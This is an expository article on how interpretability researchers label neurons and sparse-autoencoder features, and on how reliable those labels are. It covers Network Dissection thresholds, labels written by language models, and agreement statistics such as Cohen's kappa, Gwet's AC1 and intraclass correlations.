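# Reliability of Neuron and Feature Labels: Thresholds, Datasets and Raters

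## How neurons and features get their labels

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, often by attaching short descriptions to the network's parts. A network passes an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, through a series of layers. Each layer has many components, and each component produces a number for the input, called its activation. If a component's activation is high for photographs of trains and low for nearly everything else, a researcher may label it "train". A label is a concept or short description that is supposed to capture what makes the component activate.

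People use labels to see which concepts a network drew on for an answer, to watch for a concept while a model runs, and to pick components to turn up or down. To produce a label, someone has to choose inputs, decide how large an activation counts as a response, and compare the responses with a set of concepts. A different choice at any of these steps might have produced a different label. It therefore makes sense to treat a label as the result of a measurement, which could change if the measurement were repeated.

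### Units and features

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and Weng use the word "unit" for any part of a network that can have a meaning of its own and gives a single number per input. The simplest unit is a neuron, which multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a filter slides across the whole picture and produces a grid of activations, one per location. "Unit" covers both the whole grid and a single position in it. Feucht and Bau note in *Neuron Interpretation* (2024) that some researchers call the whole grid a neuron, while others call it a channel and keep "neuron" for a single position.

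Neurons are awkward to label because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active components. Let $x$ be the list of all the neuron activations in a layer at one point in a text. The autoencoder approximates it as

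$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern across the neurons, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that pattern at this point in the text, and $b$ is a constant. To get the strengths, the autoencoder multiplies the activations by a learned matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. Training penalizes both the error of the approximation and the total size of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most of them to zero for any given input. Each $f_i$ is a feature. Since it gives one number per input, it is also a unit, and someone can label it. In their main run Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Anthropic, the company that published the work, lists DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text among the things that single features represent.

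Neurons and features do not come with names. To find out what makes one of these units activate, researchers run a collection of inputs, called the probe dataset, through the network and record the unit's activations. Both of the main labeling methods start from a probe dataset.

### Network Dissection

The older method comes from image recognition. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) merged five existing collections of annotated images into a probe dataset named Broden. Most concepts are labeled pixel by pixel, so "dog" comes with a mask that covers exactly the dog in each picture. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images. The method compares each unit with 1,197 concepts, including colors, materials, objects and scenes.

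For each unit, the program passes every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation at every location. It then sets the unit's activation threshold at the value that only 0.5% of those activations exceed, and the unit counts as "on" above that threshold. Because each unit has its own threshold, a unit with generally large activations is on no more often than a unit with small ones. The grid of activations is coarser than the image, so the program enlarges it to the size of the masks by interpolation and marks every pixel where the value reaches the threshold.

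That leaves two sets of pixels to compare: those where the unit is on and those where the concept is present. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two sets divided by their combined size:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels in image $x$ where unit $k$ is on, $L_c(x)$ is the mask of concept $c$, and the bars denote pixel counts. The sums run over the whole dataset, except for images that have no annotation in the concept's category, because a picture in which nobody annotated textures should not count against a texture. The program computes the IoU for every concept and labels the unit with the highest-scoring one. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept.

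The acceptance cutoff of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues display units with labels such as "house", "dog" and "train" whose IoU lies between about 0.09 and 0.29, and even at 0.29, two equal regions share less than half of their area. A different cutoff changes how many units count as detectors, but Bau and colleagues report that the order of the networks they compared stays stable. The choice of cutoff is therefore less of a concern for comparing networks than for relying on one particular unit, because it decides whether that unit counts as interpretable.

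The list of concepts is a harder limit, because if a unit responds to something that Broden lacks, the program can only return the listed concept that overlaps most, usually with a poor score. A later version of the method, which Feucht and Bau describe, replaces the human masks with the output of an image segmentation model and counts a unit as on in the top 1% of locations instead of the top 0.5%. Both percentages are conventions, and La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, call the fixed threshold ad hoc and found that changing it changes the labels.

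### Labels written by language models

A fixed list of concepts suits a language model even less well, because its units can respond to almost anything that occurs in text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had one language model describe the neurons of another. Atkinson and Feucht describe the steps in *Automated Interpretability* (2024). Bills's team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL, took the 20 that activated a given neuron most strongly, and gave these texts and their activations to the much larger GPT-4, which wrote a short description. A model in this role is called the explainer. A second model, the scorer, then received the description and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token (a word or piece of a word). The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

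All 307,200 neurons got a label this way. Most of the labels scored poorly. The OpenAI team counted a little over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, or about one in 300. The scores also depended on which texts were used. A neuron rarely activates on random text, which leaves little to predict, so the team also scored labels on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, where the scores were higher.

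In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) introduced a cheaper way to label autoencoder features. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text and, for each feature, showed 40 excerpts of 32 tokens to an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B. The scorer's task was also simpler. It used the explainer's description to tell passages that activate the feature from those that do not. One feature was active in phrases about being forced to retreat, circling back and returning, and the explainer's label for it began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Writing the labels cost about $200 per million features and was no longer the expensive part.

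The explainer's labels depend on which examples it is given. When Paulo and colleagues gave it only the examples that activated a feature most strongly, the labels were concise and specific but missed much of what activated the feature more weakly. Sampling examples evenly across the whole range of activations sometimes produced labels too broad to mean much.

Most people encounter these labels ready-made. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, one feature of Llama 3.1 8B has a label about instances of the word "explain" and its variations. The label appears with the name of the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, and the probe dataset, 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each from a corpus named SlimPajama. These details are useful but incomplete. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the site's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) concede that automated labels depend on many "vibes-based"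 settings, including the wording of the prompt and the choice of data to show. They also tried a newer kind of model that translates activations directly into text. It gave passable labels for some features, but they do not know why it works and warn that such models can make things up.

### The common form

Both methods are versions of one search, which Yan, Oikarinen and Weng write down in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). A unit is a function $f$ that gives a number for each input. A concept is a function $c$ that gives the probability, between 0 and 1, that the concept is present in that input. The label is then

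$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C}\ \mathrm{sim}(f, c;\, D)$$

or, in words, the concept from the set $C$ that is most similar to the unit on the probe dataset $D$. The researcher has to settle every part of this expression before there is any label to report.

| Choice | Network Dissection | Bills and colleagues | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to record the unit's response, $f$ | On or off at each pixel (top 0.5%) | Activation at each token | Active or not in a passage |
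| Which concepts to allow, $C$ | 1,197 concepts in Broden | Anything GPT-4 writes | Anything Llama 3.1 70B writes |
| Who decides whether a concept is present, $c$ | Mostly human annotators | A language model | A language model |
| How to measure similarity, sim | IoU | Correlation | Success at telling active from inactive passages |
| Which inputs to run, $D$ | Broden images | 50,000 texts | 10 million tokens of text |

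The language-model methods fit the formula only loosely. The explainer proposes a candidate after seeing a few dozen examples, and the scorer measures how similar that candidate is to the unit, without a search through every sentence the explainer could write. These methods therefore require choosing an explainer and the examples it sees, two choices that Network Dissection doesn't involve.

The choice of similarity measure alone can change which labels score best, as a small example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows. A unit is tested on six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It is on for the first three, so the right label is "pet". Recall, as they call the share of "on" pictures that show the concept, gives "pet" a perfect 1, but also gives 1 to "animal", which is far too broad. Precision, the share of the concept's pictures for which the unit is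 on, gives 1 to "pet" but also to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. Asking human raters whether a label fits the top-activating examples, which Oikarinen and colleagues describe as perhaps the most common check, measures only recall.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement repeats when someone changes conditions that should not matter. Validity is the degree to which it captures what it is said to capture. A label can be reliable without being valid. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron labeled "lung opacity" that actually responds to markings one hospital puts on its images. If most patients with opacities were treated at that hospital, every new sample from the same archive will yield the same wrong label. In a milder case, Network Dissection labeled one unit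 "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". Rerunning it on the same images will return "crosswalk" again, whether or not that label is correct.

Repeating a measurement can show that a label or score is too inconsistent to be worth arguing about yet, but it cannot show that a label is true. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) study the reliability of automated scores for this reason. They leave open whether the scores capture interpretability, and treat consistency as a precondition for any claim that they do.

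Validity needs a different kind of evidence, and how much depends on the claim. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues grade the support for a feature's description. They rate it weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and moderate if the description predicts activation on unseen examples, both positive and negative. Stronger support comes from near misses and counterexamples, and from showing that the description does not fit similar features equally well. Many existing labels would do badly by these standards. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons and found high error rates and little causal effect, even for the most confident descriptions.

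A label may also correctly describe what activates a unit and still mislead anyone using the unit to change a model's behavior. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) changed the strength of features whose top-activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer" while the model was writing. At some settings, Gemma-2-2B dropped the disclaimer and wrote as a collective "we". Qwen3-1.7B wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those outputs were fully coherent.

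### Label, score and ranking

The reliability of a label can refer to its content, its score, or its unit's rank by score. The content is reliable if another explainer would still write "legal text", the score if the label would still get 0.8, and the rank if the feature would still be among the best twenty. A label can be reliable in one of these senses but not another. A stricter scorer that takes 0.1 off every score leaves the labels and the ranking unchanged, but it may push hundreds of units below an acceptance cutoff. Individual scores can also change enough to reorder the units while the average stays the same. Van der Ben and colleagues observed this, and also found that descriptions could stay similar in meaning while their scores changed considerably.

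A label's content matters to someone who uses it to learn what a part of the network does. The scores matter to researchers who compare the averages for two autoencoder designs, and the ranking matters to anyone who picks the top features to inspect or steer.

All three questions hold the unit fixed and vary only how it is measured. Whether a retrained autoencoder would find the same features is a separate question, and often it would not. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. It found strict matches for only 2% of features after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

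## Measuring agreement between labels

Researchers can test whether a label is reliable by producing it twice, with one condition changed, and checking how well the two results agree. How they measure agreement depends on the form of the results. Two raters might each answer yes or no to a proposed label, choose a category, give a score, or write a phrase. Statisticians developed standard measures for yes-or-no answers, categories and scores decades ago. There is no standard measure for phrases, even though automated explainers usually write them.

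### Verdicts from two raters

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features that control personality traits in a language model's writing. They gathered candidates by comparing pairs of sentences in which someone reacts to the same situation with more or less of a trait. Then they turned each candidate up and down while the model answered questions such as how it would behave at a social gathering. With one extraversion candidate, the answers went from "kind and respectful" at the lowest setting to "full of energy and enthusiasm" at the highest. A conscientiousness candidate was active in 88% of the conscientious sentences and only 10% of the others, yet turning it up or down barely changed the answers. So someone had to judge whether the trait was a good label for each candidate's effect.

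A second language model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and three psychologists judged the same 723 candidates. The psychologists discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The model kept 286 candidates and the psychologists kept 138, with 103 on both lists.

| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
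| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Zhang and colleagues report an overlap of 74.64%, meaning that the model kept 103 of the 138 features that the psychologists kept. This figure doesn't account for the 183 features that the model kept and the psychologists rejected, so a model that kept all 723 candidates would have scored 100%. The psychologists kept only 36% of the model's picks (103 of 286). Zhang and colleagues conclude that human oversight remains essential for precision, and in their final procedure a psychologist checks the model's decisions.

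Percent agreement uses the whole table. It is the share of items on which the raters gave the same verdict:

$$p_o = \frac{103 + 402}{723} \approx 0.70$$

An agreement of 70% is lower than a model would get by rejecting every candidate. The psychologists rejected 585 of the 723 candidates, so such a model would have agreed with them on 81%.

Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced kappa to correct for this. Let $p_{Ak}$ be the share of items that rater A puts in category $k$, and $p_{Bk}$ the same for rater B. If the two made their choices independently, but each kept using the categories as often as before, they would agree on a share $p_e$ of the items. Kappa is the agreement above that baseline, divided by the most that anyone could achieve above it:

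$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{Ak}\, p_{Bk}$$

The model kept 39.6% of the candidates and the psychologists 19.1%, so

$$p_e = 0.396 \times 0.191 + 0.604 \times 0.809 \approx 0.565, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.698 - 0.565}{1 - 0.565} \approx 0.31$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than the baseline, and a negative value means less. The model that rejected everything would get 0, despite its 81% agreement. The real model's kappa of 0.31 is better, but much lower than a reader might assume from its 74.64% agreement.

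*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that the baseline, "chance" agreement, is derived from an assumed model of how raters would have assigned categories without the agreement of interest, rather than observed directly. Most disputes about kappa are about that model.

### Several raters and partial agreement

Fleiss extended the idea to more than two raters in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (1971). His data, which R Documentation's *diagnoses* reproduces, consist of six raters' diagnoses of 30 psychiatric patients. Suppose $r$ raters judge each of $n$ items, and $r_{ik}$ of them put item $i$ in category $k$. Fleiss's kappa has the same form as Cohen's, with

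$$p_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k \frac{r_{ik}(r_{ik}-1)}{r(r-1)}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of all ratings that fall in category $k$. The observed agreement is now the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over the items. If two psychologists keep a feature and one rejects it, only one of the three pairs agrees, and the feature contributes 1/3.

Before their discussion, the three psychologists in Zhang and colleagues' study had an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, ranging from 0.63 for conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness. This is not exactly comparable with the model's 0.31, because the 0.74 measures agreement between individuals judging one trait at a time, while the 0.31 measures the model's agreement with a consensus across all traits. Still, the wide gap suggests that the model applied a looser standard, as does the fact that it kept twice as many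 candidates.

Kappa depends on the task as well as on the raters. Earlier in the study, three experts matched everyday situations to the aspect of a trait that each best illustrated. They agreed most on openness (0.93) and least on agreeableness (0.60). When psychologists judged features, they agreed most on agreeableness, and kappa for openness was only 0.72. A kappa from one kind of judgment is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same trait.

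Fleiss's kappa estimates chance agreement from all the raters' choices pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's choices separately. The two can therefore differ even with only two raters. For the table of 723 candidates, Fleiss's kappa is 0.27 and Cohen's is 0.31. The difference is small here, but reports should state which kappa they use.

Krippendorff's alpha covers more kinds of data. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, describes it as a measure for observers, coders, judges or instruments that classify things or assign values to them. It starts from disagreement:

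$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. The researcher chooses the distance. For categories it is usually 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they don't. With this distance, alpha is almost equal to Fleiss's kappa (again 0.27 for the 723 candidates). For numbers the distance can be the squared difference, and for sets of categories it can give partial credit for overlap. Alpha can also be computed when some ratings are missing, which helps when each explainer has labeled only some of the features.

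### When one category is rare

Most features are inactive on most texts. If two raters judge whether a label such as "Hebrew text" applies to each passage in a sample of ordinary text, they will nearly always both say no. Their agreement will be high, but their kappa may still be low. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes this combination as a paradox.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derived how this comes about. Suppose each rater is right with probability $a$, whether or not the concept is present, and the two make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $p_o = a^2 + (1-a)^2$, however common the concept is. If the concept is present in a share $q$ of the items, Cohen's kappa is

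$$\kappa = \frac{(2a-1)^2\, q(1-q)}{(2a-1)^2\, q(1-q) + (1-p_o)/2}$$

As $q$ approaches 0, the numerator also approaches 0 while $(1-p_o)/2$ stays the same, so kappa falls to 0. The raters are as accurate as before, but nearly all their agreement is now what we would expect by chance.

*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) contains an extreme example of low kappa despite high agreement. Two raters scored a sample of AI models on several attributes. On one attribute they agreed for 13 of 14 models, with a kappa of 0.00. On another they agreed for all 14, and the table again lists 0.00. Kappa is actually undefined in the second case, because when both raters give every item the same score, $p_e$ is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

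Gwet considers such results a fault in the baseline. In his account, raters are sure of some items and toss a coin for the rest, and only the coin tosses can produce agreement by chance. A toss leads to agreement half the time. No one can see which ratings were tosses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the ratings are spread, on the reasoning that an even spread of a rare trait would suggest guessing. With two categories and an average share $p$ of yes ratings, this gives

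$$\mathrm{AC1} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 2p(1-p)$$

For $K$ categories, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the baseline as $\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$. The effect is easiest to see with two raters who are each right 90% of the time:

| Share of items with the concept | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
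| 1% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.78 |

The bottom row is a good reason to take kappa seriously, even though AC1 looks like the better measure. When the concept is present in 1% of the items, these raters produce many more false alarms than correct detections. If one rater says yes, the other says yes only one time in six, which is poor agreement for someone who wants to know where the concept occurs.

Vach and Gerke (2023) extend the objection in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They note that AC1 subtracts $2p(1-p)$ from observed agreement, which is odd because that is the probability that two independent raters who each say yes with probability $p$ will *disagree*. If two raters each say yes to 90% of the items, they must agree on at least 80%, because their noes can cover at most 20%. At that minimum, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Gwet argued that AC1 is less biased than kappa,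 but Vach and Gerke reply that he measured the bias against a "true" value defined by his own coin-tossing model.

*Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao (2022) in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several kappas did. They recommend AC1 for small, lopsided samples, though it estimates a different quantity from the kappas.

The 723 personality features are a useful test because the right ordering is obvious. The real model, which makes a flawed attempt to find good features, should score higher than an imaginary model that rejects every candidate. But the real model has an AC1 of 0.49, and the imaginary model has an AC1 of 0.77. AC1 is therefore the wrong coefficient for this task, while kappa ranks the two models correctly.

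Low kappas still need careful interpretation. In Gwet's own example, two raters agree on 118 of 125 people, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. One rater marked two people as lacking the trait and the other marked five, with no overlap. The data therefore give no evidence that the raters can recognize the trait's absence, but seven cases are far too few to conclude that they can't. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Kraemer and colleagues answered Gwet's criticism with a similar argument, that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure if the people or things being compared are nearly all alike. The remedy is to use a sample with enough of the rare category and report the four counts, from which a reader can compute any of these coefficients.

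### Agreement between scores

Kappa with ordinary categories would treat scores of 0.71 and 0.72 as a plain disagreement. For scores the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance that is due to stable differences between the items. Let the score that rater $j$ gives item $i$ be

$$x_{ij} = \mu + t_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $t_i$ is how far item $i$ stands above or below it, $r_j$ is how generous rater $j$ is in general, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. Each of the three terms has a variance. Two versions of the ICC differ in whether generosity counts as error:

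$$\mathrm{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \mathrm{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

*Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) gives guidelines for choosing among six forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Its example, with four judges and six items, shows how much the coefficient depends on the form chosen.

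| Item | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The judges order the items in much the same way, but Judge 1's ratings average 7.7 and Judge 2's average 2.5. The estimated variances are 2.56 for the items, 5.24 for the judges and 1.02 for the remainder. Consistency excludes the variance between judges and is 2.56/3.58, or 0.71, while absolute agreement includes it and is 2.56/8.82, or 0.29.

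Both of these are two-way forms, which require the same judges to score every item. If each item has its own judges, you can't tell a harsh judge from a poor item, so only a one-way form is possible. The one-way form compares the variance between items with all the variance within them. It gives 0.17 for the same 24 scores when we ignore which judge gave each one. Alpha with squared differences gives a similar value, 0.15, because it also counts differences in the judges' generosity as disagreement.

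For labels, the choice between consistency and absolute agreement depends on how the scores will be used. Consistency is enough for picking the top 20 features, since a uniformly stricter scorer doesn't change the ranking. Absolute agreement is the relevant measure for an acceptance cutoff. Using a consistency ICC to support a cutoff can be badly misleading, as the gap between 0.71 and 0.29 suggests.

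The remaining choice is whether to report the reliability of a single judge's score or of an average over several judges. This gives each of the three designs two forms, for six in total. Averaging the four judges raises absolute agreement from 0.29 to 0.62 and consistency from 0.71 to 0.91. The higher figures apply only if later users will also average four judges. A researcher who tests four scorers and then labels a million features with one of them should report the single-score figure.

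*Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (1993) shows that for yes-or-no ratings, Cohen's kappa can be interpreted as an ICC under a suitable model. Both measures depend on how much the items vary. If every label in a sample scores between 0.70 and 0.75, even small differences between scorers will produce a low ICC. An ICC from a varied set of features is therefore a poor guide to the ICC for a set that a researcher has already filtered for good labels. Generalizability theory also divides the variance in scores by source, but adds further terms, for instance for the dataset and the threshold.

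### Labels in free text

The simplest comparison, exact match, counts two explainers as disagreeing completely if one writes "legal text" and the other writes "language typical of contracts". It can be too strict even when raters choose from a list. For *Auto-Features* (2026), Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues asked annotators to match phrases in car advertisements to entries in the manufacturer's equipment list. Annotators could choose several of about 16 options, some of which were near-duplicates. Two annotators gave identical answers in only 52.5% of the comparisons. In another 25%, their choices overlapped but one of them had picked more. For the same judgments, the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared picks divided by the total number of picks, was 0.69, kappa was 0.64, and alpha with partial credit for overlap was 0.56.

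Embedding similarity goes to the other extreme and can be too lenient. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with related content. The similarity of two labels is the cosine of the angle between their lists. This handles synonyms well, but it also tends to give high scores to labels that share a topic or wording but differ in meaning. For example, "the first word of a sentence" and "the last word of a sentence" are almost the same phrase, but they rarely pick out the same word. A similarity of, say, 0.8 also doesn't mean much by itself, since labels for unrelated features may score well above zero too. One way to supply a baseline is to use alpha with one minus the cosine as the distance, so that $D_e$ comes largely from labels that belong to different features. This corrects the scale, but labels with similar wording and different meanings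 can still score too high. Van der Ben and colleagues found that similar descriptions can have quite different scores, which is a reason not to rely on wording alone.

Another option is to match each phrase to a fixed list of concepts and then apply kappa or alpha. The score is easy to interpret, but whoever does the matching becomes another rater, with errors of their own. The score also depends on how detailed the list is. "Golden retriever" and "dog" count as agreement if the list has one entry for dogs, but as disagreement if it has an entry for each breed. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss's kappa to raters who choose more than one category, including categories in a hierarchy, which suits lists of this kind.

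The most direct approach is to compare what the labels predict. For each label, a scorer predicts whether the unit should be active on each input in a common set. The two sets of predictions form a 2 by 2 table like the one for the psychologists. An example from Oikarinen and colleagues uses six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The labels "pet" and "dog" lead to the same prediction for five of them, with a kappa of 0.67. "Pet" and "animal" agree on three, with a kappa of 0, because "animal" applies to every picture and so doesn't distinguish between them. Exact match would have counted both pairs as disagreements, though an embedding model might well have judged the labels in each pair similar enough to agree.

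This method measures the practical difference between two labels, but it needs well-chosen inputs. If the inputs were only the dog and cat pictures, "pet" and "animal" would be indistinguishable. On random text, both labels for a rare feature would predict inactivity nearly everywhere, and the prevalence problem would recur. The set should therefore include inputs that fit at least one label and near misses that might separate the two. Even then, high agreement means only that the labels are interchangeable for that scorer on those inputs, and both could be wrong about the unit.

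### Verbal bands

Many papers describe kappa values in words, usually using the scale from Landis and Koch (1977), who called agreement slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they offered the scale as a guideline and acknowledged that its divisions were arbitrary.

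Later authors disagree about where the divisions fall. Ventirozos and colleagues follow Landis and Koch in calling their 0.64 substantial, but Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, reserve the word for 0.80 and above. The psychologists' 0.74 is substantial on Landis and Koch's scale but not on the stricter one. The choice of coefficient can also change the description. Agreement for the model's verdicts on the 723 features is "fair" by kappa (0.31) and would be "moderate" by AC1 (0.49) on the same scale, although Vach and Gerke say the scale should not be applied to AC1.

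A general scale for kappa cannot account for how much errors matter in a particular use. The kappa here is 0.31 however the model's labels are used. If psychologists used the model only to shorten their reading list, they would have 286 candidates to check instead of 723 and would lose 35 of the 138 good ones, which may be acceptable. If a developer used the model's list unchecked to adjust a product's personality, 183 of the 286 features would be ones the psychologists had rejected.

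## How the activation threshold changes the label

Network Dissection uses an activation threshold and an acceptance cutoff, which are easy to confuse. The activation threshold affects the overlap between a unit and every concept, so changing it can give the unit a different label. The acceptance cutoff is the minimum overlap the winning label needs for the unit to count as interpretable. Raising it lowers the number of interpretable units but doesn't change any unit's label.

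An acceptance cutoff matters more when many scores lie near it. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), Dalal, Sarker and colleagues labeled 50 neurons of an image classifier and collected new pictures of what each label named. They accepted a label if at least 80% of those pictures activated the neuron, and 20 labels passed. With a cutoff of 70% they would have accepted 24, and with 90% only 12. Anyone with the list of scores can redo this calculation, but to test a different activation threshold, a researcher has to go back to the activations and search for labels again.

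### A ceiling on the overlap

Some of what happens when the threshold changes is pure arithmetic. Suppose a unit is on at a fraction $q$ of all locations and a concept covers a fraction $p$. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two regions, and their combined area can't be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}$$

with equality when one region lies entirely inside the other. At Network Dissection's threshold, $q$ is 0.005. A concept that covers 10% of the pixels can then reach an IoU of only 0.05, even if the unit is never on anywhere else. A concept that covers more than 12.5% can never exceed the acceptance cutoff of 0.04. (Strictly, $p$ and $q$ refer only to the images that count toward the concept's IoU.)

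The highest possible IoU changes a great deal as the threshold falls and the unit is on in more places:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Unit on at top 0.5% | Top 5% | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

IoU favors concepts that cover about as much area as the region where the unit is on. This can decide the label even when the unit only slightly prefers one concept to another. For example, if animals cover 5% of a dataset's pixels and dogs cover 2%, dogs make up 40% of the animal area. A unit responds only to animals, and slightly more strongly to dogs. When the unit is on at the top 0.5% of pixels, "animal" gets an IoU of 0.1, and "dog" scores higher once 46% of those pixels lie on dogs, even though the other 54% lie on other animals.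 When the unit is on at the top 5%, "animal" gets an IoU of 1.

A lower threshold also raises the IoU that a unit can get by accident. If the places where a unit is on had nothing to do with the concept, the expected overlap would be $pq$, and the IoU would be about

$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

If the unit is active at half of all pixels, this gives 0.23 for a concept that covers 30% of all pixels and 0.01 for one that covers 1%. The value increases with $p$, so a unit with random activations tends to get the label of the largest concept. At a low threshold, the value for that meaningless label can easily exceed 0.04.

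### Labels as the threshold falls

La Rosa and colleagues studied how the threshold affects the labels of 100 units from the last layer of a ResNet18 network trained to recognize places. They used Mu and Andreas's extension of Network Dissection, which labels each unit with a logical formula, in this case of up to three concepts, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". At first they counted a unit as active only at its top 0.5% of activations, then widened the range in steps to the top 50%. As the range widened, colors made up a growing share of the labels and objects a shrinking share. They then repeated the procedure starting from the weakest activations above zero.

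They argued that the larger on region could not explain the shift by itself, even though it overlaps more with large concepts. One reason they gave was that a larger region also overlaps more with small concepts, whose IoU should approach 1 faster. But once the on region is larger than the concept, the highest possible IoU falls as the region grows. For a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, it drops from 0.50 at the top 0.5% to 0.02 at the top 50%. Lowering the threshold therefore favors large concepts.

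They also point out that colors and objects moved in opposite directions despite having similar average segmentation areas. But IoU adds up pixels over the whole dataset, so $p$ depends on how many images contain the concept as well as on its size within them. Grey occurs in nearly every photograph, while any particular kind of object occurs in far fewer, so two concepts with segments of the same size can have very different ceilings.

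La Rosa and colleagues' comparison of strong and weak activations is much better evidence. Ranges of equal size at the top and bottom produced labels with different mixtures of colors, objects and other categories. Because $q$ is the same, every concept has the same ceiling in both ranges, so the difference must come from where in the images the activations occur. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the labels, although it explains more of the shift than they acknowledge.

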